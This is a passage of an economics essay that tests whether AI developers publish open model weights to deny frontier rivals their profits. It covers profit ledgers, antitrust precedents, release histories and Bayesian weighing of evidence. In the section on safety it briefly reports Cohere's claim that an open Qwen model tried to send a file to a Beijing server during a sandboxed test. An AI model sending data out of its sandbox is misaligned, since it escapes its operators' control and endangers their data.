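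The Seventh Circuit's *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business* (2006) opinion rejected the claim. Judge Frank Easterbrook described predatory pricing as a three-stage process in which prices fall, competitors leave, and the survivor charges monopoly prices. Wallace didn't claim that the third stage would ever come, and Easterbrook thought it couldn't, because the GPL "keeps price low forever". He added that serving one more user of existing software costs nothing, so the efficient price is zero. Free software also hadn't driven out paid software, since far more people used Microsoft Office than the free Open Office.

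RedMonk makes a similar comparison when it discusses the accusation that China is dumping AI models. It argues that "dumping", by definition, fits open models no better than it fits open-source software.

But the judges didn't decide whether anyone had wanted to hurt Wallace or Microsoft. They didn't need to find out why IBM, which sold servers with Linux on them, had contributed code to the project. "Forever" also means less for an AI model. The GPL covers later versions that build on the same code, whereas Moonshot can keep its next model closed whatever licence it gave K3. Easterbrook noted that software becomes obsolete if nobody maintains it, and a model near the frontier may be out of date within months.

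### A rent denier may never raise its prices

Rent denial doesn't require the third stage, recoupment. A government that wants American companies to earn less succeeds as soon as their prices fall, and so does a founder acting out of spite. If we required a plan for recoupment, we would wrongly clear both. As Kaplow (2024) explains, when a company has no plausible prospect of recoupment, we can rule out only the explanations that depend on it.

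Other developers might expect to earn the money back from something other than the model they gave away. In Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022), Pietro Crocioni and Liliane Giardino-Karlinger dispute the conventional view that a predator must sacrifice profit and recover it in the same market. A developer that is behind could publish this year's model, wait for the leader to cut its research budget, and charge for a better closed model two years later while the first stayed free.

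For judging motives, then, we can keep the comparison from the no-economic-sense test and drop the requirement of recoupment.

### A ledger for an open release

The comparison comes down to a list of gains and losses, leaving out whatever the developer gains from its rivals being poorer:

net gain from opening = extra profit elsewhere + costs saved − profit forgone on access to the model − cost of the release

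A hypothetical developer that also runs a cloud business has spent $200 million training a model. If it keeps the model closed, it expects to make $150 million from selling access over the model's life, after paying to run it. If it publishes the weights, some customers will go to cheaper hosts or run the model themselves, and the developer will make only $70 million.

| Effect of publishing | Change in profit |
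|---|---|
| Customers who stop buying access | −$80m |
| Preparing the weights and helping hosts | −$5m |
| Cheaper and easier hiring | +$15m |
| Improvements by outsiders that the developer can use | +$10m |
| More customers for its cloud business | +$30m |
| Cheaper tools and hardware, because others now build for its model | +$10m |
| **Total** | **−$20m** |

A developer that cared only about these items would keep the model closed. If it releases the model anyway, something else must be worth at least $20 million to it. That could be denying rivals their profits or acting on a belief in openness.

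The answer depends most on the first row, where the $80 million of forgone profit assumes that the developer has enough computers to serve every customer. Suppose it is short of chips and could make only $120 million with a closed model. If it still makes $70 million after publishing, it gives up $50 million rather than $80 million, and the total becomes a gain of $10 million. No further motive is then needed to explain the release, although the model, its licence and its rivals are unchanged. The release breaks even if the developer forgoes $60 million of profit.

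A developer with a shortfall of $20 million may need only a mild wish to hurt its rivals. If it expects the release to cost the leader $1 billion, valuing each dollar of that loss at two cents is enough to make up the difference:

lowest value that would tip the decision = shortfall ÷ the leader's expected losses

In the previous section, Moonshot's fee for hosts set an upper limit on how much Moonshot could value a dollar of the leader's losses. The ledger sets a lower limit, if rent denial is the only motive it leaves out. If the lower limit were above the upper one, rent denial alone could not explain the release.

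The $200 million for training isn't in the table because the developer has spent it either way. Counting it would make the developer lose $50 million with a closed model and $70 million with an open one, which is still a $20 million difference. So an open developer's overall loss is no evidence that it is trying to hurt anyone. Training costs matter more when a developer is deciding whether to train its next model, because it hasn't yet spent the money. Even then, Areeda and Turner would not treat an unprofitable investment as predatory, because future demand and costs are too hard to predict.

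Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) formalize part of this calculation in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their setup, a developer chooses how open to make its model, and another company then adapts it for a particular use. Opening the model loses the developer some revenue but improves its reputation and shifts hosting costs to others. The developer generally prefers to keep its model closed when the model is already good.

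One reason is that outside improvements matter less to a strong model. With the model fully open and running costs at a tenth of revenue, the other company adds 0.45 units of performance, whatever the starting level. That raises a weak model from 0.1 to 0.55, but a strong one only from 2 to 2.45. Qiu and colleagues include no benefit from a rival's losses, so their result fits Lerner and Tirole's account of why laggards open their products.

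### Nvidia

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." That makes sense for a company that could sell the model for billions, but Nvidia makes its money from chips. RedMonk lists Nvidia's Nemotron family among the few large, strong American open models, and thinks Nvidia's hardware margins can cover the cost of developing the Nemotron models.

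Suppose Nvidia could make $100 million by keeping a Nemotron model closed and earns 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of chip sales. Releasing the model pays if it leads customers to buy $200 million more in chips, which would be a very small part of Nvidia's sales. This is Spolsky's argument about complements, and it applies even if OpenAI and Anthropic lose nothing.

Nvidia even has a reason to avoid harming the companies that train frontier models, since they buy enormous numbers of its chips and might buy fewer if open models cut their income. Nvidia could still gain overall if many smaller customers bought chips to run open models, and it might prefer not to depend on a few very large buyers.

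Open models don't necessarily increase chip sales. About a month after DeepSeek published an impressive model in December 2024, Nvidia's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars. If an open model does the same work with far fewer chips, and people don't respond by using AI much more, Nvidia sells fewer chips. Nvidia's own releases are more likely to increase sales, because it can design them to run well on its hardware.

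### Meta

Meta sells advertising, so publishing Llama 3.1 in 2024 cost it little income, and even modest gains could justify the release. If Meta spent $5 billion a year running AI, and outside engineers found ways to cut that by 2%, it would save $100 million a year. On these assumptions the release would pay for itself even if rivals lost nothing, so we don't need rent denial to explain it.

The calculation changes if Meta wants to sell access to its models. Xu and colleagues note that in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, through its own apps and an interface for other companies' software, without publishing the weights.

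Meta's advertising income could also let it lose money on models to hurt OpenAI. Areeda and Turner considered predation unlikely unless the predator could survive losses for longer than its victims. Meta and Nvidia meet that condition better than any start-up. But their ordinary business reasons for publishing are also unusually good, so the companies that could most easily afford rent denial are among those whose releases are easiest to explain without it.

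### A start-up that sells little except access

A company like Moonshot has no advertising business or chip sales to benefit from a free model, and it loses income from its main product whenever a customer moves to another host. RedMonk considers the finances of open-weight start-ups even more uncertain than those of the closed leaders. Releases by this kind of developer are the most likely to lose money when any harm to rivals is left out of the calculation, but such a loss alone would not show that the developer meant to deny rivals their profits.

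Several ordinary gains, such as promotion, could fill the gap instead. Areeda and Turner saw little harm in a small or new company giving its product away for a while, because customers can try it without relying on advertising. They wouldn't count a long giveaway as promotion. A start-up can't withdraw published weights to end the promotion, but it can charge for its next model.

Another benefit is a higher price for the company's own shares. Suppose a start-up raises $1 billion from investors who value it at $33 billion, and $3 billion of that valuation comes from the attention an open release attracted. At a $30 billion valuation, the founders and earlier investors would have had to give up about $100 million more in shares to raise the same money. For a company with modest sales, that saving could outweigh all the income it loses to hosts. It counts in this test because it doesn't depend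 on making anyone else poorer, unless investors were paying more because they expected the release to weaken the leader.

Too few chips, and foreign customers who won't send data to China, also reduce the sales that a Chinese start-up gives up by publishing.

State support makes this test harder to apply. RedMonk reports that China helps finance companies including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI fund. If officials made funding conditional on open releases, a release could pay for the company even though it gave up large sales. The company would then be publishing for the funding, and we would have to ask why the government provided it. The government might want to deny American companies their profits, or it might want Chinese factories to have cheap AI. If we counted only the company's gains and losses, we would miss the first possibility.

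### Merck's public gene sequences

The drug company Merck faced a similar choice in the 1990s. It funded Washington University in St. Louis to read fragments of human genes and put them in public databases. Late in the project, BioWorld reported that the partners had deposited 366,592 sequences from about 50,600 genes. Scientists had worked out the function of only about 4,000 of the human genes in the public databases, so outside researchers had a great deal left to do.

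Other companies were collecting the same kind of data privately. Human Genome Sciences, for example, hoped to profit from patents and from selling drug companies access to its collection. Nobody can normally patent something that is already public, so each fragment that Merck's partners published made it harder for rivals to get patents. Merck also got a cheap supply of information for its own drug research.

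Whether the project passes the test depends on how we imagine rivals avoiding a loss. Suppose the project cost Merck $10 million, brought it $6 million worth of research by outsiders, and saved it $20 million in payments that owners of gene patents would otherwise have received. If somebody had compensated those owners, Merck would still have gained $26 million, more than the project cost, so it would have gone ahead. But if publication had somehow left the patents intact, Merck would have gained only $6 million, so it would not have gone ahead.

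The imaginary grant to rivals corresponds to the first version, and by that standard Merck was securing a cheap input. That standard predicts behaviour better, because Merck would have lost interest once it no longer needed gene data, however rich the patent owners were. Still, one could reasonably say that Merck meant to break up a competitor's business. The same ambiguity arises when a company publishes a model to force its suppliers to charge it less.

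It is also unclear how much Merck's project changed what rivals did. BioCentury's *Human Genome Sciences, The Institute for Genomic Research other research news* (1995) records that the two organisations announced an online database with 174,472 of their own partial sequences in October 1995. Merck's project may have made secrecy less valuable to them, but the notice doesn't mention Merck, and they could have had scientific reasons for publishing.

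### Objections to the test

Salop (2006) argues in *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard* that courts shouldn't make profit sacrifice the sole or a required test, partly because a company can harm competitors cheaply. He points out that burning down a rival's factory might cost only the arsonist's fee. Similarly, a lagging AI company that would earn almost nothing by keeping its model closed can publish it and hurt the leader without any visible sacrifice.

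The U.S. Department of Justice also worried that conduct could do enormous damage and still pass the looser version because it earned $1 of profit that didn't depend on the harm. These objections are serious for a court, which has to protect competition, but they matter less for identifying the decisive motive, which doesn't depend on how much damage followed. Salop himself accepts that profit sacrifice may be useful as one type of evidence of purpose.

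It is harder to separate the gains that depend on weakening a rival from those that don't. Suppose Moonshot sells more of its next model. The test should count the extra sales made because programmers got used to K3, but not those made because Anthropic could no longer afford to train a better model. Next year's accounts would record both simply as sales. It can also be unclear which alternative to compare the release with. A developer could have published a smaller model, waited six months or licensed the weights privately, and each choice gives a different figure for what it gave up.

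A company may also misjudge its own interests. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that businesses sometimes miss the most profitable option because they don't know about it. A founder who overestimates the value of publicity will publish a model that should have stayed closed, and to outsiders the resulting loss looks like a sacrifice made to hurt rivals.

The biggest problem is that outsiders don't know how many customers Moonshot expected to lose, what a good recruit is worth to it, or how many more computers it could have rented. In the example above, a modest change in one estimate reversed the answer, and the uncertainty in real estimates will be much larger than that change.

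Suppose an outsider estimates that a release lost $20 million, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $50 million. The probability that the release really failed to pay for itself is then only about 66%. If the outsider thinks that half of such failures come from rent denial and the rest from conviction or bad judgement, the probability that rent denial was decisive is about 33%. An estimated loss of $150 million with the same uncertainty would make it nearly certain that the release didn't pay for itself, but would raise the probability of rent denial only to about 50%. Better financial accounts would not raise it further, because they can't show which of these causes explains the loss.

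## Comparing a developer's releases when it is behind and when it has caught up

Even good financial accounts can't show why a release lost money, but comparing the developer's releases at different distances from the frontier may help. A developer that believes in openness should keep publishing its models after it catches up with the leaders, while one that publishes only to deny them profits should stop once it has profits of its own to protect.

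### Why compare a developer with itself

Comparisons between developers are much less reliable, because the developers may also have different businesses. Suppose a chipmaker is ten points behind the leader on some benchmark and publishes its model, while a company that sells access to models is level with the leader and keeps its model closed. The chipmaker might publish even if it led, because free models increase demand for chips, and the other company might stay closed even if it fell behind, because it has nothing else to sell. Being behind would then predict which company publishes without influencing either decision.

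A company's owner, main business and culture usually change slowly, but its gap with the leading developers can change in months. If a chipmaker released its models openly when it was ten points behind and stopped when it caught up, its chip business couldn't explain the change.

For each flagship, meaning the strongest model a developer offers at the time, the observer should record:

- the date of release
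- whether the developer published the weights, and when
- the gap to the leaders on that date, on a named index
- what else had changed since the previous flagship, such as the management, the price or the law

Smaller models should be recorded separately, because a developer can publish them without exposing its main product to competition. OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights in 2025 but kept its best models closed.

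As the gap with the leader narrows, a developer that believes in openness or sells chips should stay open. A rent denier should close its models, but so should a developer that cares only about its own income and not the leader's. As Lerner and Tirole argue, a company has less to lose by opening a product that is behind, so it has more to lose as the product improves. A developer that closes its models after catching up is therefore behaving as a rent denier would, but also as almost any other business would.

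A developer's decision to stop releasing its models openly is more informative if it is still behind than if it has caught up, because the leader is still earning the profits that open releases were supposed to reduce.

### Measuring the gap

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine or ten tests of economically useful work, covers most of the models discussed here. Its scores are comparable only within one version. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max a score of 56.6. A later DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, gives the same model 47, because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between.

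Ignoring the revision can produce large errors. Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 in April 2026 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August, which looks like a gain of five points. If the revision lowered Muse Spark's score by as much as it lowered Qwen3.7-Max's, the April model would have scored about 42 on the August scale, and the gain would be about 15 points.

How far behind a developer is also depends on the test. In April, Muse Spark was five points behind the leaders overall but ten points behind in coding, where much of the money is made.

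### Meta

Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023, and in 2024 Zuckerberg presented Llama 3.1 405B as an open model at the frontier. Its successor, Llama 4, did badly. *Life After Llama*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into the model's training data. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work.

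| Date | Flagship | Weights | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open | At the frontier, by Meta's account |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open, except the largest model | Disputed |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | 52 (leaders 57, older index) |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | 53 |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed; Meta published a version on 15 October | 57 (Kimi K3 60) |
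| Early September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not published | Closer to the leaders, by Meta's account |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Behind only Claude Opus 5.5 |

The April 2026 row matters most because Meta closed its flagship before catching up with its rivals. The flagship, Muse Spark, ranked fourth overall. It scored 47 in coding, against 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 56 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Meta acknowledged the weakness.

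If Meta had been publishing Llama mainly to reduce OpenAI's profits, it had little reason to stop when it did. OpenAI was still ahead, and a free model ranked fourth in the world would have limited what OpenAI could charge for many tasks. Belief in openness and the wish for cheap tools would also have been reasons to publish. Meta's desire to sell access was a reason not to, and *Life After Llama* reports that the company was already offering selected partners a preview of a paid service. According to eWeek, Meta said it withheld the model for safety reasons. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's promise at the launch that the Muse family would include open models.

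One could reply that Meta acted on the gap it expected rather than the gap it had. It was building an enormous data centre and reached the frontier six months later. A company that expects to earn rents soon has little reason to push down prices in its future market, even if it was willing to do so before. This reply weakens the evidence against rent denial but doesn't turn it into evidence in favour, since a company with no interest in its rivals' profits would have made the same preparations.

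Meta still cared about its rivals' margins after it stopped releasing its weights. It priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". With its advertising income, Meta can put pressure on those margins by selling a closed model cheaply. Observers should therefore record a model's price as well as whether its weights were released, because a developer can stop publishing weights and still try to lower what its rivals earn.

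Keeping the model closed also let Meta collect data. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a version of the service that costs $0.20 per million output tokens, less than a twentieth of the standard price, for customers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. Meta would get much less of this data if customers ran the model on somebody else's computers.

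### Meta's return to openness

On 10 August 2026 Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta almost certainly released Glimmer's weights that day, although RedMonk described them as still "coming soon" when Meta made its promise about Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published the same day, calls the model "released today" and explains how to download and run it. Willison (2026) also welcomed it that day in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, and eWeek gives the same release date.

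Meta also kept its promise about Spark, though it took longer than the "coming weeks" eWeek had reported. It released the weights on 15 October, 66 days later, as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, explains that Meta gave the August model additional safety training because people who download the weights can run them without its other safeguards. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that this training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point.

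The delay made the promised release less significant. According to Nolan, Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when Meta promised to release its weights. By the time Meta published them, it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days earlier, Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had published no benchmarks to support its claims for Wonder. However, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents results and links to a fuller report, and Lambert ranks the model behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

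Meta went back to publishing models in August, but not its best ones. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Wang explains that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance.

The explanations based on reputation and ecosystem capture best predicted this change. The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises the model's rank. Lambert notes that two competitors, Reflection and Mistral, had announced their own models' scores, and that Meta released the weights of a stronger model before either could release its own. Meta also supplied tools for adapting the model while keeping something better to sell.

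Rent denial predicted the release of Muse Spark Open less well. Lambert ranks the model behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that anyone could already download, so it added little to the pressure on the leaders' prices. It may have added more pressure among American companies that avoid Chinese models. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, and for some of those users Muse Spark Open may be the first good free substitute for the leaders' models.

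Kitson suggests a regulatory motive, which is to qualify for the EU's exemption for open-source models. That could explain the release of Glimmer, which has a standard Apache 2.0 licence, but not that of Muse Spark Open. Large companies need a separate licence from Meta to use Muse Spark Open, and a model with that kind of condition loses the exemption.

### Alibaba

Alibaba has published small Qwen models for years, but it has usually kept the largest ones, called Max, closed.

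| Date | Flagship | Weights | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed | – |
| 2026, before Kimi K3 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | 56.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 57.2, older index) |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, text only | 58 (Kimi K3 60) |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, behind on another |

Alibaba's Max line goes back to January 2025, but Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model whose weights anyone could download. Reports that Alibaba abandoned an open tradition with Qwen4-Max are therefore misleading. Qwen3.8-Max is the exception, and any explanation of Alibaba's behaviour has to account for it.

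Alibaba's gap to the leaders doesn't explain why it kept Qwen3.7-Max closed and made Qwen3.8-Max open, since its standing hardly changed between the two. Qwen3.7-Max ranked between fifth and seventh in the world, depending on how one counts the different settings of each model, and Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth.

Rent denial doesn't explain it either. Qwen3.7-Max was the strongest Chinese model when it came out, and hosts could have used it to undercut American companies if Alibaba had released it openly, but Alibaba kept it closed. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max only after Moonshot had released a slightly better model for free. By then, another open model could do the leaders much less additional harm.

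The main change was competition from K3. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai within days of K3's launch, started selling access on 2 August, and published the weights soon afterwards. A customer who wanted the best Chinese model could now get K3 from any host that carried it, so Alibaba had less to gain from withholding its own weights. Meanwhile, Moonshot and Z.ai were getting the attention that goes to the strongest open model. Alibaba also kept image input and the ability to read very long documents for its paid service. All of this fits reputation and ecosystem capture as motives.

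In November Alibaba closed its flagship again. Whether it had caught up by then depends on the test. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports figures from Alibaba's own charts. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6.

This turn is what one would expect from a company that wants to earn money from access. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* had already inferred from Alibaba's closed models, and from its decision to start charging for the coding tool Qwen Code, that the company wanted revenue more than reach. But like Meta, Alibaba kept competing on price after closing the weights, rather than using its exclusive control to charge more. It priced Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max.

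### Moonshot

Interconnected describes the poor response to Moonshot's first Kimi model, after which the company made its first switch, from closed to open releases. This switch would be expected if Moonshot wanted to build its reputation, but not if its motive was rent denial, because an obscure company with an unpopular model had little chance of affecting OpenAI's income.

Moonshot has improved a great deal since then. It released K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later. K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a few other closed models. Moonshot kept publishing its weights as the gap narrowed, but it started requiring large hosts to reach an agreement with it.

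Moonshot's next flagship was Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched around 23 October 2026. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), it uses the same base as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. Moonshot first sold access through its own service and promised to release the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Articles that mention "Kimi K3.1" appear to mean this model.

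In charts that Alibaba published in November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well above the 59.6 for Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. Alibaba had no reason to flatter Moonshot, so the figure is more credible than if Moonshot had published it. One benchmark doesn't show that Moonshot had reached the frontier, but the company was no longer far behind, and it had a model it could sell.

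A shortage of computers predicted everything Moonshot did with K3 and K3.1 Pro, including the fee for hosts. Belief in openness predicted that Moonshot would keep publishing, but not that it would tighten the terms. Rent denial predicted that Moonshot would keep publishing as long as it remained behind overall, but it did not predict the fee either.

The clearest test would be whether Moonshot still released its next flagship model openly if it had enough chips to serve all its customers. If it did not, the chip shortage was probably the deciding reason for its earlier open releases.

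### DeepSeek and Z.ai

DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu) have reportedly kept releasing the weights of their flagship models. In December 2024, DeepSeek released the weights of the model that alarmed Nvidia's investors, and it was still using the permissive MIT licence for V4 Pro in August 2026. When it wanted more money that month, it raised the price of its own service and left the weights open.

Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which matched K3's score of 60. Lambert dates the launch to 18 August, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives 14 August. The earlier date is more likely because it fits the two-week safety delay that Z.ai had planned to end on 28 August. Z.ai's only move away from openness was to require a security review from the largest hosts.

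We can learn little about a developer's motives if it never changes course. DeepSeek's record would look the same whether it believed in openness, lacked chips or wanted to hurt OpenAI. But the two companies and Moonshot help us interpret Alibaba's behaviour. Chinese developers all face American chip controls and the threat of sanctions. If those pressures alone had made Alibaba close Qwen4-Max, we would expect Moonshot to have closed K3.1 Pro too, but Moonshot published it less than two weeks before Alibaba's launch.

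The comparison is imperfect because the same threat can affect companies differently. Alibaba is far larger than Moonshot and has much more foreign business to lose. It also has its own cloud business, so it depends less on outside hosts.

### Being ahead of the best free model

Meta and Alibaba have tended to close a flagship that is better than any open model and to open one that isn't, so their decisions seem to depend on how the flagship compares with open models rather than with the leader's model. Alibaba closed Qwen3.7-Max when it was the strongest Chinese model and nearly all the strongest open models were Chinese. It opened Qwen3.8-Max when K3, an open model, was better. Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which also scored below K3, and closed Muse Wonder, which was stronger than any open model. Qwen4-Max is a mixed case, since Alibaba reported that it beat K3.1 Pro in coding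 but it scored far below K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench.

This matters because rent denial predicts the opposite. The first section's price calculation shows why. Suppose again that the leader's work on a job is worth $30, that any model costs $5 to run, and that hosts sell open models at that cost. A developer must decide whether to publish its new model:

| Best free model so far | Developer's new model | Most it can charge if it stays closed | Leader's highest price if it stays closed | Leader's highest price if it publishes |
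|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work worth $15 | Work worth $24 | $14 | $20 | $11 |
| Work worth $24 | Work worth $23 | $4 | $11 | $11 |

In the first row, publishing costs the leader $9 a job, but the developer gives up as much as $9 a job in profit on its own sales. In the second row, the developer couldn't cover its running costs with a closed model, so it gives up nothing by publishing, and the leader isn't hurt. A developer interested mainly in its own income from access would therefore publish only in the second case, while a rent denier has a reason to publish only in the first.

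Judged this way, Meta and Alibaba have behaved like companies protecting their own income. Moonshot is the exception, because it published K3 even though K3 was better than any earlier open model. A rent denier would do that, but so would a company with too few computers to earn the profit in the first row. The fee for hosts favours the second explanation.

The pattern is somewhat suspect because it was drawn from the same few releases it is supposed to explain. It would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the next few. It is also based only on benchmark scores, and a customer that won't use a Chinese model may not consider K3 a substitute, however well it scores.

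### What else changed at the same time

Comparing a developer's earlier and later releases works only if little changes apart from its gap with rivals. But Meta replaced the leaders of its AI work and spent fourteen months rebuilding it before Wonder appeared. Wang's group may have been less attached to openness than the researchers who built Llama. Alibaba's Qwen team also lost some of its leaders before Qwen3.7-Max came out. At both companies, new management could explain the move towards closed models even if the gap had never changed.

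Investors were also pressing for results. Meta had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres and computing equipment, and its shares rose by as much as 4.7% on the news of Wonder. Investors might welcome a closed model because it can earn money, but they might also welcome an open one that gets attention. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness in August partly to reassure them that it could still compete. Because pressure from investors can explain a turn in either direction, it is nearly useless for predicting one.

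A developer with spare computers can serve its own customers and has less need for other companies to host its models, so Meta's new data centres gave it another reason to keep Wonder closed. Moonshot's shortage of computers gave it a reason to keep its models open. If a developer catches up with its rivals because it has obtained more chips, it stops being behind and short of computers at the same time, so an observer can't tell which of the two had led it to release open models.

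Safety is the hardest factor to separate from profit, because a more capable model is usually both more dangerous and more valuable. One can look at whether the developer tries to make the model safe enough to publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights. Meta's safety training for Muse Spark Open had a similar purpose. Alibaba also removed data that would have made Qwen4-Max better at attacking computers, but kept the weights closed. Safety could still have contributed to that decision, since outsiders can retrain an open model. Alibaba also faced an embarrassing incident in October, when the AI company Cohere said that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

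These precautions also make "open" a less precise label than it looks. Moonshot published a model with weaker hacking skills than it might have had, and Alibaba published one that couldn't see images. Someone recording only whether the weights were available would miss both changes.

RedMonk says American developers are growing more reluctant to publish their models partly because they fear distillation. That fear is a plausible reason for Meta to delay Muse Spark Open until it had something better. It is a weaker reason to stay closed altogether, because competitors can also collect answers from a paid service, as American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing.

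Fear of sanctions may have influenced the Chinese developers, but the direction is unclear. A company that expects a ban might publish quickly so that American customers can keep using the model, or hold back to avoid provoking Washington. Alibaba opened its first Max model in August, soon after officials threatened sanctions, and closed the next in November. In October, the Irish news site TechCentral.ie reported that US federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek. That ban may have made Alibaba more cautious, but Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights after it.

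### How little these histories can prove

With only five companies, even a perfect match between catching up and closing could be due to chance. Suppose exactly two had caught up with the leaders, and the same two had closed their flagships while the other three stayed open. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so if catching up had nothing to do with closing, this match would still happen one time in ten. The real record fits the pattern much less well, since Meta closed before it caught up and Alibaba changed course twice.

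Counting every release separately doesn't help much. Alibaba's run of closed Max models probably reflects one policy applied several times, so it is closer to one piece of evidence than to five or six. Changes in release policy are more informative, but there have been only a handful.

An observer's choice of index and flagship model can also change the result. Meta was five points behind in April 2026 by one measure and ten by another. Its October release looks like a return to openness if judged by Muse Spark Open, but like continued closure if judged by Muse Wonder. An observer who chooses the index and the flagship after seeing the outcome can make nearly any explanation fit, so it is better to choose both before the next release.

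A developer may also catch up partly because it closed its models, which would reverse cause and effect. It can earn more from closed models and, as Meta does, collect customers' prompts to train the next one. Meta closed its models six months before it had a frontier model. We would expect that order if closing had helped, though Meta's spending on computers probably mattered a great deal more.

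Meta's April closure is still useful evidence. Suppose that 25% of laggards whose decisive motive was rent denial would close a flagship while five points behind, compared with 50% of other laggards. These figures are invented, and they allow for some rent deniers expecting to catch up soon. The closure would then lower a 50% probability of rent denial to about 33%. A much lower estimate from this evidence alone would require confidence that Meta didn't already expect to reach the frontier that year, and its investment in data centres suggests that it did expect to.

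## Combining the evidence in two worked cases

With invented figures, Meta's decision to close a flagship while it was behind lowered the probability of rent denial from 50% to 33%. That was one piece of evidence, but most releases come with several, which often conflict. Moonshot wants money from the companies that host Kimi K3, which counts against rent denial, but it also published its best model in full, which counts in favour. To reach a verdict, an observer has to weigh each fact and combine the results.

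### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The observer starts with prior odds, which express how likely a claim seemed before any of the evidence came in. If a claim has a 20% probability, it is four times as likely to be false as true, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The observer then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence:

final odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × …

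A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the prior odds are 0.25 and two facts have ratios of 4 and 0.5, the final odds are 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

The claim to test is that rent denial was the decisive motive. It is false if Moonshot wanted its rivals to lose money but would have published K3 at the same time and on the same terms anyway. Several motives can be decisive at once. In the first section's example, publishing cost $100 million and brought gains of $45 million, $50 million and $20 million, so the developer would have stayed closed if any one of those gains had been missing. The probabilities that each motive was decisive can therefore add up to more than 100%, and proof that a chip shortage was decisive wouldn't by itself rule out rent denial.

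Choosing the prior is harder than multiplying. The prior should reflect how often a developer in this position would publish mainly to hurt a rival. A start-up probably wouldn't do so often, because every other company chasing the leader would share the benefit. A prior of 20% seems reasonable, but someone persuaded by Burns might start at 75%. Giving every possible motive an equal share doesn't work, because splitting one motive into two would change the answer.

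### Five pieces of evidence on Kimi K3

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, made a remark that sounds like rent denial in a March 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues. He said that opening a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that laggards might do it "to stir things up". Moonshot's own models were still closed, so he was talking about other companies. He also said that a laggard's model has no value if it stays closed, which gives the laggard a reason to publish even if the leader loses nothing. By August 2025, after Moonshot had begun opening its models, he was emphasising customers, such as a start-up that could train a specialised legal assistant on top of Kimi K2. He later praised Chinese openness in a China Daily interview republished by BCCCI, but any founder of an open developer would say the same. The 2024 remark warrants a ratio a little above 1.

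The strongest evidence against rent denial is the licence, which requires large hosts to make a deal with Moonshot. A developer trying to push down the leader's prices would be unlikely to ask for that.

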